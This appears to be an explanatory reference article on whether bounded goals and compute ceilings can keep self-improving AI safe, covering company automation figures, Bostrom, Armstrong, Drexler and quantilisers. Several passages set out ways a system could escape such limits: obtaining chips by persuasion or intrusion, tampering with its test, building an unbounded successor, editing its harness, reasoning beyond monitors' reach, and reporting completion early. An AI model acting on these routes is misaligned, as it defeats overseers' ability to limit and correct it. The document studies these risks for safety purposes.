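# Bounded Goals and Compute Limits for Self-Improving AI

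## Self-improving AI and the two kinds of limit

Recursive self-improvement is a hypothetical process in which an AI system designs a better AI system, which designs a better one in turn, with little or no human work. Every system after the first is a successor, whether it is a modified copy of its predecessor or a newly built model. Researchers disagree about whether the process would be fast, be slow or stall. Many worry that if it were fast, people would be unable to understand or correct the resulting systems.

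One proposal for keeping self-improvement safe is to give the system a goal it can finish and to control how much hardware it gets. The hope is that a system that has finished its goal will have no reason to go on, and that a system short of chips could not get far even if it did. Because the first limit applies to the system's goal and the second to its abilities, either can fail while the other holds.

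### From Good to "seed AI"

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea of self-improving AI its classic form. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that outdid people at every intellectual task would design better machines than people could. Those machines would be even better designers, and Good had no doubt that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

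His argument begins with a machine that is already smarter than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, later coined the term "seed AI" for a system that can change its own architecture as well as learn new material. A seed AI need not start out superhuman, as long as it is good enough at improving itself to become so.

Both versions are about design skill. The case for limiting hardware starts from the need for physical chips, and power to run them, to turn a design into a working system. The chips are needed to run the experiments that separate good ideas from bad ones, and then to train the result.

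### What companies already do

AI companies already practise automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of AI development whether or not people still direct it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, uses a similarly broad definition, which covers any use of AI that speeds up AI research and development, up to and including full automation. A chatbot that fixes a bug in a training script counts. Recursive self-improvement requires much more, because the system has to take over the decisions about what to build, and its successor has to be able to do the same.

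In an experiment described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI agents did advanced research but did not build a successor. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in roughly a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% of it over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

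Anthropic reserves the term recursive self-improvement for a system that could design and develop its successor fully autonomously, and wrote of that point, "We are not there yet". Others use a slightly looser definition. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, allows for "little to no help from humans". The companies say they have not met either definition. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that models could not yet build successors without people but might be able to "in the near future", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

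### How far automation had gone by late 2026

The companies reported most of the numbers here themselves, using definitions they chose, and some of the numbers come from a document meant to sell shares.

The best-known figure is Claude's share of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, which the company put at more than 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure covers lines that reached production and that Anthropic could attribute to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because the company's attribution has gaps and the remaining lines include auto-generated files that no human typed. By September the share of contributions was above 90%, according to the company's stock-market filing, as reported in Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

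The volume of code has grown even more. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. According to the filing, the average for the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. A more than fivefold jump in three months suggests that part of the increase comes from how it was measured, since a few people running many agents can pull the average far above what is typical.

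Code is only part of research, and Anthropic itself said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated what the figure does imply. He assumed that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025 and applied standard economic models, all of which implied that coding agents more than double a researcher's total output. He presents this as his own opinion, says some METR colleagues disagree, and notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no other human did.

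Another Anthropic measure, the R&D Automation Index, is meant to cover all of the company's AI research and development. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation, that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL4 the AI "leads", doing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that 26% of the work was at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and that more than 90% was at AL3 ("collaborates") or above. None reached AL5, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains would require a system to find a problem, decide what to do about it, and build, test and deploy a solution with no human involvement. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, so the 26% is a share of recorded work rather than of progress.

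In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote, and people still set the priorities. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

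The one outside check is by METR, which spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research and published its findings on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. This is better evidence than a company's report on itself, but readers cannot check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

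Staff who used Anthropic's strongest internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. So the same company has 45 times the code, 12 times the self-reported productivity and 1.9 times the rate of progress. The baselines differ, and self-reports of this kind tend to run high, but much of the gap is what one would expect. Anthropic points to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing by which the parts of a process that have not sped up cap the pace of the whole. Suppose that coding were half of the work and became 45 times faster. The work would then take 1/2 + 1/90 of the old time, and the whole would go just under twice as fast. (The half is invented for the example, and the closeness to METR's figure is luck.)

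Humans' remaining role is mostly to choose the direction of research, and there is little evidence on how well models can do this. Anthropic asked models to suggest a better next step at 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down a wrong path. A Claude judge preferred the suggestion of the best model in April 2026 to the human's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the human's choice had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

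More figures like these may not settle the matter. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that capability benchmarks may not reflect real automation, and they propose other measures, such as capital's share of research spending. Toner and colleagues are more pessimistic because the experts at their workshop made such different assumptions about how AI research works that they could interpret the same data in opposite ways.

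### What a self-improving system can change, and what it cannot make

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts 1,250 recent papers by what the system improves. The harness is the easiest part to change. It is everything around the model that makes it an agent: prompts, tools, memory, and the code that decides when to stop. A system can rewrite these as ordinary text files, and the changes accumulate. It can also generate data or rewards for its own further training, which changes its weights, the numbers inside the model that training sets. It can change the evaluator, which is the test or judge that decides whether one version is better than another. Finally, it can work on the research process by inventing training methods and, in the extreme case, building a successor from scratch.

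Chen and colleagues use "bounded self-refinement" for improvement against a fixed, external evaluator, and "open-ended" self-improvement for systems that also change the criteria by which they improve. Nearly all the papers they collected are about the bounded kind. They acknowledge that this is weak evidence about the frontier, since outsiders can see work inside the leading companies only through what those companies publish.

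A self-improving system can help design a better chip, but a factory has to make the chip and a grid has to power it. Anthropic lists the pace of chip fabrication and grid expansion among the constraints that might limit AI progress before intelligence does. This dependence on factories and grids is the physical basis for a compute limit. Compute is the processing that chips do, which engineers count in operations or chip-hours (one chip running for one hour). A compute limit is a ceiling on the chips or operations that a system, project or company may use.

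Software can get around such a ceiling in two ways. It can gain access to more existing chips by persuading someone to supply them, renting them or breaking into them. It can also do more with the chips it has. Algorithmic efficiency is the capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute, so if a successor doubles it, the same ceiling allows twice as much capability as the people who set it intended. How far these efficiency gains could go depends partly on how easily research labour can replace compute in producing progress, which economists measure as the elasticity of substitution, and on whether each gain makes the next one easier.

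### Four places to put a limit

Suppose a company tells a system to raise its score on a benchmark to 90% within 10,000 chip-hours. That is enough to run 100 chips for 100 hours or 1,000 chips for ten. The system may edit its harness, retrain its weights or build a successor. The company can limit the system in four places.

A goal is bounded if a system can fully meet it, or if it stops counting after a set amount, time or effort. "Raise the score to 90%" is bounded, while "raise the score as high as possible" is unbounded. The bounded goal has utility U = 1 if the score reaches 90% and U = 0 otherwise, so 97% is worth no more than 90%. How a system pursues this goal depends on how it chooses actions. A maximiser picks the action with the highest expected utility, which here means the plan most likely to reach the target, however elaborate. A satisficer accepts any action whose expected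 utility passes a set level, say 0.95, and may take the first adequate plan it finds.

The company can limit the **duration** of the work by setting a deadline, after which the work stops or no longer counts. It can also impose a waiting period, during which it may not use a new model to develop more capable ones. This lengthens the time between systems without changing how much each one improves on the last. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" among its five principles for legislation. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, while The Straits Times reports that Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days.

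The hardware limit is the 10,000 chip-hours, and its scope matters as much as its size. In August 2026 OpenAI put extra security restrictions on work with Astra, its newest model. In the following week, within the training workloads that the company analysed, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. The restriction was a security measure and was not meant to cap total compute, but the result suggests that a cap on a single model or project mostly moves the work elsewhere unless there is also a cap on the whole company.

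The company can require a person to approve each change to the weights, or each successor, before it runs. Chen and colleagues distinguish a human "in the loop", who reviews every change, from a human "on the loop", who audits outcomes while an automatic signal does the routine checking. At scale, companies drift toward having humans on the loop. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor screened their actions and, according to Raj, blocked about one decision in 47,000. A separate system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reached a human.

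### Limiting what a system can do and shaping what it wants

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes two broad approaches to a dangerous AI system. Capability control restricts what the system can do, for example by running it on an isolated computer, restricting its inputs and outputs, or keeping an off switch. Motivation selection shapes the system's goals so that it would not do harm even if it could. The compute limit and the approval steps are capability control. The bounded goal is a modest attempt at motivation selection, since it tries to limit how much the system pursues without requiring it to share human goals. A time limit is capability control if people enforce it by cutting the power, and motivation selection if it is written into the system's objective.

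Capability control does not require anyone to know the system's aims, and an operator can count chip-hours from outside. There is no comparable outside check for a bounded goal. In the running example, the company tells the system to aim for 90%, but training may have left the model with different aims, and researchers cannot yet reliably determine a model's aims from its weights. If the system does adopt the bounded goal, however, it has much less reason to fight the ceiling.

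Containment here means keeping a system's effects within limits that people set, whatever its goal. Weak containment is a limit that slows or reduces harm but that nobody can rely on alone. Bostrom treats capability control in roughly this way, as a supplement to motivation selection, because a more capable system is better at finding the flaws in its confinement. Weak containment is still useful. If the benchmark system turns out to have a goal other than reaching 90%, a compute ceiling that holds limits it to what it can do with 10,000 chip-hours and gives people more time to notice.

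Using both limits is safer than using one, but how much safer depends on whether they fail for separate reasons. A company might set the wrong target but count its chips correctly, in which case the ceiling still limits the system's compute. But a system that pursues its 90% target by any available route may find that more chips would help it get there, which gives it a reason to break the compute limit.

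## Arguments about how a goal-directed system treats its limits

Most arguments about bounded goals start from an idealised agent that chooses its actions well in pursuit of some goal. Researchers can use these arguments to find a gap in a limit before anyone builds the system, but not to estimate how likely a real system would be to find it.

### Finite tasks and construction in stages

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, makes the most developed case for bounded goals in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argues that customers want services, such as a translation or a circuit layout, so people need not picture advanced AI as a single agent with lasting aims. Each task has a scope, a deadline and a budget, and the system that does it needs no goal that outlasts the job. Drexler thinks AI research could work the same way. One service might propose model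 designs while others write the training code and test the results. The technology as a whole could then improve recursively even if no single system improved itself.

Drexler also thinks that strong optimisation can act as a constraint. A developer who optimises a system hard for one task, and counts resource use against it, also selects against using resources for anything else. A translation service that used some of its resources to acquire servers would lose to one that only translated.

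Human researchers would still apply the services' insights and build the new systems, according to *Book Review*, a Slate Star Codex essay on Drexler's report. Someone could in theory automate all of AI research, but the essay calls that a "weird idiosyncratic project" that would be nobody's first choice. That forecast has held up poorly. OpenAI is working towards an automated AI researcher, and the computer scientist Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes a company called Recursive that is "all in" on self-improvement. Drexler's arrangement may still be safer, but companies are not moving towards it on their own.

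Steve Omohundro, another computer scientist, made a similar proposal from a more pessimistic starting point. He had argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to protect itself, gather resources and keep its goal unchanged. In *Autonomous technology and the greater human good* (2014), he responded with a "Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy". Developers would start with systems so constrained that they could be mathematically proven to stay within limits, for example on the hardware and resources they use. Those systems would help people design and check slightly more capable ones. Developers would move to the next stage only with high confidence that it was safe.

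Omohundro's early stages rely heavily on the hardware limit, and developers could come closer to proving that this limit holds than they could for any other part. A chip scheduler is ordinary software, and its designers can state exactly what it must never do. Nobody can yet prove anything comparable about the aims of a large trained model. Drexler's approach avoids that problem if a system with a finite task does only a finite amount of work, an assumption Bostrom challenged.

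### Exactly one million paperclips

Bostrom imagines a factory AI that aims to make as many paperclips as possible and turns the Earth, then much of the universe, into paperclips. *Superintelligence* argues that asking for exactly one million instead may not help, because a reasonable system never assigns zero probability to having failed. It may have miscounted, or its memory of the count may be false. While any doubt remains, counting again has a higher expected utility than stopping.

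Some invented numbers show how this works. Let U = 1 if there are exactly one million paperclips and U = 0 otherwise, and suppose the system is 99.9% sure that it is done. Stopping now has an expected utility of 0.999. Suppose also that a recount would find and fix nine mistakes out of ten. With one recount, the expected utility is

0.999 + (0.001 × 0.9) = 0.9999.

A second recount raises the probability to 0.99999. After n recounts the remaining doubt is 0.001 × 0.1ⁿ, which never reaches zero, so a maximiser with nothing else to weigh always gains by counting again. All the recounts together can add no more than 0.001, but the goal doesn't penalise effort, so any gain justifies any amount of effort.

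In practice, recounting the paperclips in the same way would soon stop helping, because if the method is faulty, each recount will repeat the error. The maximiser would then gain more from a different kind of check, such as better sensors or more computers to look for errors in its own reasoning. Its doubt about the count would therefore lead it to seek more resources, and Bostrom calls the result "infrastructure profusion".

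The benchmark system from earlier has the same problem. Suppose its goal is a true ability of 90%, which the company measures with 1,000 questions. If it scores 91%, there is still roughly a one in seven chance that its true ability is below 90% and it was lucky with the questions. At 94%, there is almost no such chance. A maximiser therefore has a reason to push well past the target, even though the surplus adds nothing towards its goal. The company could instead define success as scoring 90% on a single run of the test. This would remove the doubt about sampling, but a lucky run would then count as success.

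Bostrom makes an exception for systems with a special kind of motivation and for goals that penalise plans with very wide effects, so his conclusion applies to goals that mention only the paperclips. People eventually stop recounting because they have other things to do, and the natural fix is to give the system other things to do as well.

### Putting a price on effort

Suppose each recount uses up 0.00005 of the system's utility. The first recount gains 0.0009 and the second gains 0.00009, so both are worth doing. The third would gain only 0.000009, less than it uses up, so the system stops.

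A penalty on each unit of effort also caps the total effort for the whole job. If the penalty is c per unit, no plan that uses more than 1/c units can beat doing nothing, because success is worth at most 1. With a penalty of 0.00005 per unit, the cap is 20,000 units. This is a substantial repair because it limits effort that would otherwise be unlimited, and the company does not have to teach the system anything about human values.

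A penalty on effort limits only the effort it measures. If a company penalises the system for chip-hours on the company's own cluster, the system incurs no penalty for using chips it obtains elsewhere or for work it persuades a person to do. The penalty also makes harmful shortcuts more attractive if they take little measured effort. Suppose an honest improvement takes 8,000 chip-hours and tampering with the test takes ten. A maximiser that expected both plans to work equally well would otherwise be indifferent between them, but the penalty makes it prefer tampering.

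A goal can also penalize delay. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a system whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. It has no reason to seek greater intelligence or hoard resources, because doing so would delay the milk. But once the milk has arrived, this goal doesn't stop the system from checking forever that it has. A fixed deadline is better, because if the task is to deliver the milk within ten minutes, nothing the system does after that can change whether it succeeded.

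A deadline may also discourage self-improvement. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, describes an "optimization trap", in which the expected utility of improvement is so high that the system never returns to its original problem. A system short of time may prefer only a little self-improvement, since the process is slow and its results are hard to predict. Testing takes up much of the time. Turchin reports a chess programmer's estimate that confirming a 1% improvement in a chess program takes more than 10,000 games. But a maximiser still has reason to use every resource within reach before the deadline, so a deadline works better with a ceiling on hardware.

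Bostrom has a more elaborate scheme that penalizes disobedience, which John Danaher describes in a summary of the book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. People hold a supply of tokens, which are secret numbers and the only thing the system values, and release them one at a time while it cooperates. The first token brings 99% of the utility the system could ever have, the second brings 99% of the remainder, and so on. Bostrom supposes that the risk of losing the next token is less than 1% for a cooperating system and at least 2% for a defecting one.

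Cooperation has much higher expected utility in most cases. The risk in defecting lowers expected utility by at least 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. All the later tokens together are worth only 0.01, so even a plan certain to secure them all is not worth the risk if cooperation offers more than a 1% chance of getting them anyway. Bostrom still had doubts, because the system might come to distrust the people who hold the tokens, or worry that someone would replace them, and take precautions that could themselves be dangerous. His calculation also depends on the system always believing it has a real chance of getting caught.

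### Systems that accept "good enough"

A simpler idea is to let the system stop before it is certain. In the comments on *Superintelligence 13*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant suggested that a system should halt and wait for instructions once it is 99.95% sure of having improved its objective by 1%. Such a satisficer has no reason to recheck its result after it passes the threshold, and people can inspect the result before they ask for more. But the threshold does not restrict the methods the system uses to reach it.

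Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, exploited that freedom in a short post on the forum LessWrong, *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). If his satisficer needs an expected nine paperclips, it can stop when it is 90% sure that it has made ten. He then compares two ways of going on:

E(U, if an agent is maximising U) ≥ E(U, if an agent is satisficing U)

E stands for expected value. The inequality holds because a maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes does not. (Armstrong sets aside cases in which others punish an agent for being a maximiser.) So if remaining a satisficer would be good enough, becoming a maximiser would be too. For a self-improving system, becoming a maximiser may also be easier, because rewriting itself is simple and the original task may be complicated.

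The word "want" in the title is too strong for this argument, since a satisficer is indifferent among all the actions that pass its threshold. A commenter, BruceyB, gave a case in which becoming a maximiser is the only action that passes. A game-show contestant needs an expected nine paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, she can accept nine or refuse and get ten. A satisficer accepts the nine because nine is enough, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5 and misses her target. A maximiser refuses the nine and expects (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so the contestant meets her target only if she becomes a maximiser before the toss.

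Her problem comes from judging one move at a time. Other commenters pointed out that a satisficer that judged whole strategies could plan to refuse the nine without rewriting itself. Armstrong took this as support for his view, because a satisficer that plans this way already acts like a maximiser. That is true when the target is only just within reach, as on the game show, but when many strategies reach the target, the satisficer can still choose a modest one.

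Much of the remaining disagreement was about what to cap. Armstrong's satisficer caps the expected number of paperclips. It would accept a gamble with one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is ten. Some commenters preferred to cap the number of paperclips that count in each outcome, so that a tenth paperclip adds no value. That system rejects the gamble, and on the game show it has no reason to change, since it values nine and ten paperclips equally. But it is a maximiser with a bounded utility function, so it has Bostrom's reason to keep recounting.

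Armstrong concluded that, without very well-made rules against every way a satisficer could write a maximiser, people should assume that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers. His argument does not support so strong a conclusion, because it shows only that a dangerous action would meet the satisficer's threshold. The danger depends on which of the actions that meet it the system takes. One commenter thought a satisficer might make modest demands, because trying to take over the world would arouse opposition and could fail. A satisficer that searched through plans starting with those that needed the fewest resources would finish most ordinary tasks before it considered writing a maximiser.

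In 2015 Armstrong called a later post *Satisficers' undefined behaviour*, and that title is a better description of the problem. The definition of a satisficer leaves open which adequate action it takes, so its safety depends on how the designer fills the gap. (Quantilisers, which choose at random from the better end of a range of ordinary actions, are one way of filling it.)

### Why a goal may not bind the successor

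Another commenter on Armstrong's post thought the real danger was that a satisficer can often meet its goal easily by building a helper that gathers resources and maximises, and that the helper may carry on after the satisficer has stopped. Self-improvement is an unfavourable case for satisficers because their task is to build a more capable system, so doing so will be among the first plans they consider.

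In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) points out that recursive self-improvement could replace most of a system's source code from one generation to the next. He suggests thinking of the system as trying to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. The new system may not keep those goals, however, and a bounded goal gives the original system little reason to make sure that it does.

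In the benchmark example, the utility depends only on the score, not on what the successor does afterwards. Suppose the system can build either of two successors. One has the same bounded goal and a 98% chance of reaching the target. The other pushes its score as high as possible and has a 99% chance. A maximiser builds the second, and a satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 may build either. The company may therefore end up with a successor that has no stopping point, even though it set one for the original system.

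A system with an open-ended goal would have more reason to care what its successor pursues, because everything it could still gain depends on that. It therefore has an incentive to pass its goal on intact, and theorems on goal preservation formalize this incentive under strong assumptions. A system with a bounded goal has almost nothing left to gain once its task has been scored. The company chose a bounded goal so that the system would be indifferent to what happens after the task, and that indifference extends to its successors' goals.

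Even a system that tried to pass its goal on to a successor might fail. If it trains the successor, it has the same difficulty as a human developer in telling what goals the training produced.

The company could extend the goal to cover successors, for example by adding that no successor may have an open-ended aim. But this condition never expires, and the system could never be completely sure that every successor, direct or indirect, complied. It would therefore have the same reason to keep monitoring them as it had to keep counting paperclips. A condition that expires with the project is safer, provided that software outside the system's control shuts every successor down at that point, but the company is then relying on containment rather than on the goal.

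Conitzer raises a related objection to plans for having AI take over alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue what people intend). If people take no further part, building the final automated researcher is their last alignment work, and the process then depends on whether they got it right. He doubts that they could do it well without a clearer idea of what might happen. A company that sets a bounded goal and does not inspect the successors is in a similar position, since it can choose the stopping point only once.

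### How much hardware is safe

A compute limit can constrain a successor whatever its aims, because every successor needs chips. Bostrom calls hardware limits "stunting", a term that also covers restrictions on a system's memory and data. According to Danaher's summary for IEET, he thinks stunting poses a dilemma, because too much makes the AI just another piece of "dumb" software and too little lets it overcome the restrictions.

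The dilemma depends on the gap between the least capability the system needs to do useful research and the least it needs to obtain more hardware than people have given it. If useful research requires less capability, a compute limit can work in the range between the two levels. Otherwise, there is no such range. Bostrom's argument does not establish where either level lies, so it shows that there is a risk but not how serious it is.

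Developers can widen the range with better security, which makes additional hardware harder to obtain. The range also depends on the task. A system can be excellent at peptide chemistry and poor at breaking into data centres. These abilities are much harder to separate in AI research, which consists largely of writing software and running it on clusters of chips. A system would need the same skills to find and use somebody else's cluster.

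An informal trial by Conitzer gives some support for compute limits. As an ordinary user, he asked an AI system to train as large a language model as it could in its environment. The system did the whole job from one general prompt. When he asked for improvements, it tried and evaluated many, apparently with some success. The resulting model was still far weaker than the system itself. This did not surprise him, because he assumed his compute allocation would allow only a small model. The system could carry out the steps of building another model but lacked the hardware to build a good one, which is how a compute limit is supposed to work.

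Less reassuringly, Conitzer also suggested that if scale matters so much, a few key algorithmic improvements might be enough for a system to train a model more powerful than itself without obtaining more chips. Yampolskiy does not count buying more hardware as recursive improvement, since it does not make a system better at improving itself. In his view, recursive improvement requires new algorithms. A ceiling on chips blocks growth from added hardware but only slows growth from new algorithms, by making each algorithm harder to test.

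Some readers of Bostrom thought he was making the problem too hard. The notes in *Superintelligence 13* quote a review by Brian Clegg, who wanted more thought about simple ways to pull the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station. This is a good answer for a system that runs on one site and that people have decided to stop, but a poor one if the system has copies elsewhere or its operators see nothing wrong.

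According to the same notes, even if the ceiling holds, a limited system may fall behind an unlimited one built by a less careful group. On this view, hardware limits resemble a slowdown of AI research in that they give people more time to find a better solution. The notes add that this view might be too pessimistic, because a controlled system could be almost as useful as an uncontrolled one or could help create a more stable situation.

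### The people who supply the chips

A system may not need to steal chips if it can persuade people to hand them over. At an event in October 2026 held by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, Conitzer joined a working group on the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. The group found that it had to clarify the term. One possibility was that people would keep supplying hardware or approving steps, and the AI would do everything else. Conitzer worries that these people might stop understanding what was happening and let the process continue because the AI argued that it was safe.

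Conitzer compares people who approve an AI's successors with a judge who must decide on bail after an opaque AI system has labelled the defendant "high-risk". He reasons that if experienced judges defer to a fairly simple system in a familiar setting, people will find it hard to resist a superhuman AI making claims about an even more capable one. He gives no figures on how often judges defer. The comparison may understate his case, because a judge sees many similar defendants and later learns what became of some of them, while someone approving successors would see fewer systems, each more capable than the last.

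Deference matters most when people may raise the limit on request. If the limit is fixed at 10,000 chip-hours whatever the system argues, the person in charge of the chips does not have to judge whether the successor is safe. But a fixed limit also blocks harmless, useful requests, and the people who set it will feel pressure to make exceptions.

Reviewers also have too much to read. In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) considers 10,000 AI researchers that each produce 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, or about 10¹² tokens a day in total. A thousand people who each read 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week read about 10⁸ words a day, averaged over the week, so the AI researchers write about 10,000 times as much as the people can read. If the number of AI researchers grows with the world's computing capacity, at about 3.3 times a year, that ratio reaches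 about a million after four years. The assumed speed is high for a single agent, but at a tenth of that speed the AI researchers would still start out writing about 1,000 times as much as the people can read.

People do not have to read every token to oversee an automated researcher, just as the head of a laboratory reads papers without following each researcher's every thought. But Lermen points out that other AI systems would have to write the summaries, and that people would then depend on those systems to be reliable. Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents already relies on this kind of summary. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning are also a fragile form of oversight, because models do not always reason in writing and an automated researcher might adopt more efficient methods that people cannot read.

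A compute limit would ease the problem, since growth in compute is what widens Lermen's gap. But even a modest compute budget produces more text than people can read. If the benchmark system spent 1% of its 10,000 chip-hours on written reasoning, at 1,000 tokens a second per chip, it would produce 360 million tokens. If each token were a word, one person reading full time would need about twelve years to read them all.

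Lermen also expects reviewers' attention to fade. People who watch a competent automated process tend to stop double-checking after the first few rounds of good results, as researchers have documented in other kinds of automation. False alarms make them more complacent, and even a true alarm does not tell them how to understand or fix the underlying problem. Approval steps may therefore be weakest after a long run of safe successors, when the system is also most capable.

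### Do the premises hold?

Many of these worries rest on instrumental convergence, the idea that some means, such as power and resources, are useful for a wide range of goals. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* separates two claims that people base on this idea. The first is that AI systems will seek power, because power helps with many goals. The second is that alignment is difficult, because it is hard to find useful goals for which power would not be valuable. Thorstad challenges the appeal to instrumental convergence in both cases. Bounded goals matter most to the second claim, because their supporters hope that they are useful goals for which power would not be valuable.

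Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli tested whether the argument for power-seeking applies only to maximisers. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), they studied decision procedures that can be given different targets by changing a parameter. They proved that many such procedures, including some satisficers, tend to favour whichever option leaves more outcomes open, across most ways of shuffling the same utilities among the outcomes.

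A satisficer can tend to stay on without preferring to, because staying on leads to more of the possible outcomes. Suppose that shutting down leads to one outcome and staying on can lead to any of three others. If exactly one of the four outcomes is good enough, and it is equally likely to be any of them, a satisficer has to stay on in three cases out of four. If all four are good enough and the satisficer picks one at random, it also stays on three times out of four.

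When all four outcomes are good enough, the tendency comes entirely from the random choice. A satisficer with a rule to shut down whenever shutting down is good enough would shut down every time. The theorem therefore raises a concern about satisficers that treat all adequate outcomes alike, and it suggests giving them a preference for the least intrusive adequate action. This preference does not help when shutting down is not good enough, for example when the system has not yet reached a benchmark target.

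Gallow is more sceptical of the general argument. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), he uses decision theory to ask what a rational agent would tend to choose if its desires were random. He finds that it would tend to leave less to chance, preserve its desires and keep more choices open for later. He does not find a general tendency for it to improve itself or acquire resources, and concludes that the tendencies he does find give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome.

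Gallow's doubts count more against confident predictions about unknown goals than against the worry that a company's self-improving system will seek compute. A random goal may have no particular use for chips, but AI research does, so a system with a benchmark target has a reason to seek compute whether or not most other goals would give it one. The tendency to leave less to chance is also a more general form of Bostrom's example, in which a system keeps recounting what it has made.

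The more basic objection is that present AI models do not maximise a fixed goal. Developers train a language model to predict text and then adjust it by rewarding good answers and completed tasks, but they do not write a utility function into it. Its aims depend heavily on the prompt and can change mid-conversation. Such a model will usually report that it has finished, sometimes before it has, and it will not keep counting forever because of a one-in-a-thousand chance that it is wrong.

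This weakens both Bostrom's and Armstrong's arguments as predictions about current systems and the case for bounded goals. If a model has no fixed goal, a developer cannot give it one that is reliably bounded. "Stop at 90%" is then an instruction the model may not follow, and records of agents that exceeded their limits are better evidence of how often it fails than calculations about a hypothetical paperclip-making agent. Training could also bring models closer to the idealised agent. Rewarding completed tasks favours any behaviour that helps complete them, which on long, difficult tasks may include extra checks and resources.

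For now, the stopping point is often outside the model, in a line of the harness that checks the score and ends the run. This line works whatever the model's goals are, as long as the model cannot change it. The benchmark system has permission to edit its harness, so the company would have to keep the line somewhere the system cannot edit.

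## What has been proved about bounded objectives and self-modification

Researchers have formally proved parts of these arguments, but many of the theorems assume an agent with a fixed design, which a self-improving system does not have.

### Choosing at random from the better actions

A satisficer's safety depends on which adequate action it takes, and Armstrong worried that it might become a maximiser. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule for choosing the action. Her "quantiliser" starts from a trusted range of actions, such as the code changes a careful engineer might make, with a probability p(a) for each action a. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random according to their original probabilities. With q = 1 it imitates the engineer, and as q shrinks towards 0 it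 behaves increasingly like a maximiser.

The probabilities of the actions that survive the cut add up to q. The quantiliser multiplies each of them by 1/q so that they add up to 1 again. Its probability P(a) of taking any action therefore satisfies

P(a) ≤ p(a)/q.

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted range. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, gives the example of q = 0.01, where the factor is 100. If the engineer's choices would cause disaster one time in a million, the quantiliser's would cause it at most one time in 10,000.

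The designers don't have to know which actions are harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to taking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The choice is very likely safe even though nobody has inspected the apples. A maximiser might choose the rotten apple every time if whatever made it rotten also made it score well.

Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee achieves higher expected utility, according to *when to use quantilization*, a LessWrong post on her results. A rule that made some action more than 1/q times as likely as in the trusted range would break the guarantee if all the harm came from that action. For the same reason, a penalty on unusual actions is a poor substitute. A maximiser with this penalty still tends to settle on one action, which could be arbitrarily harmful.

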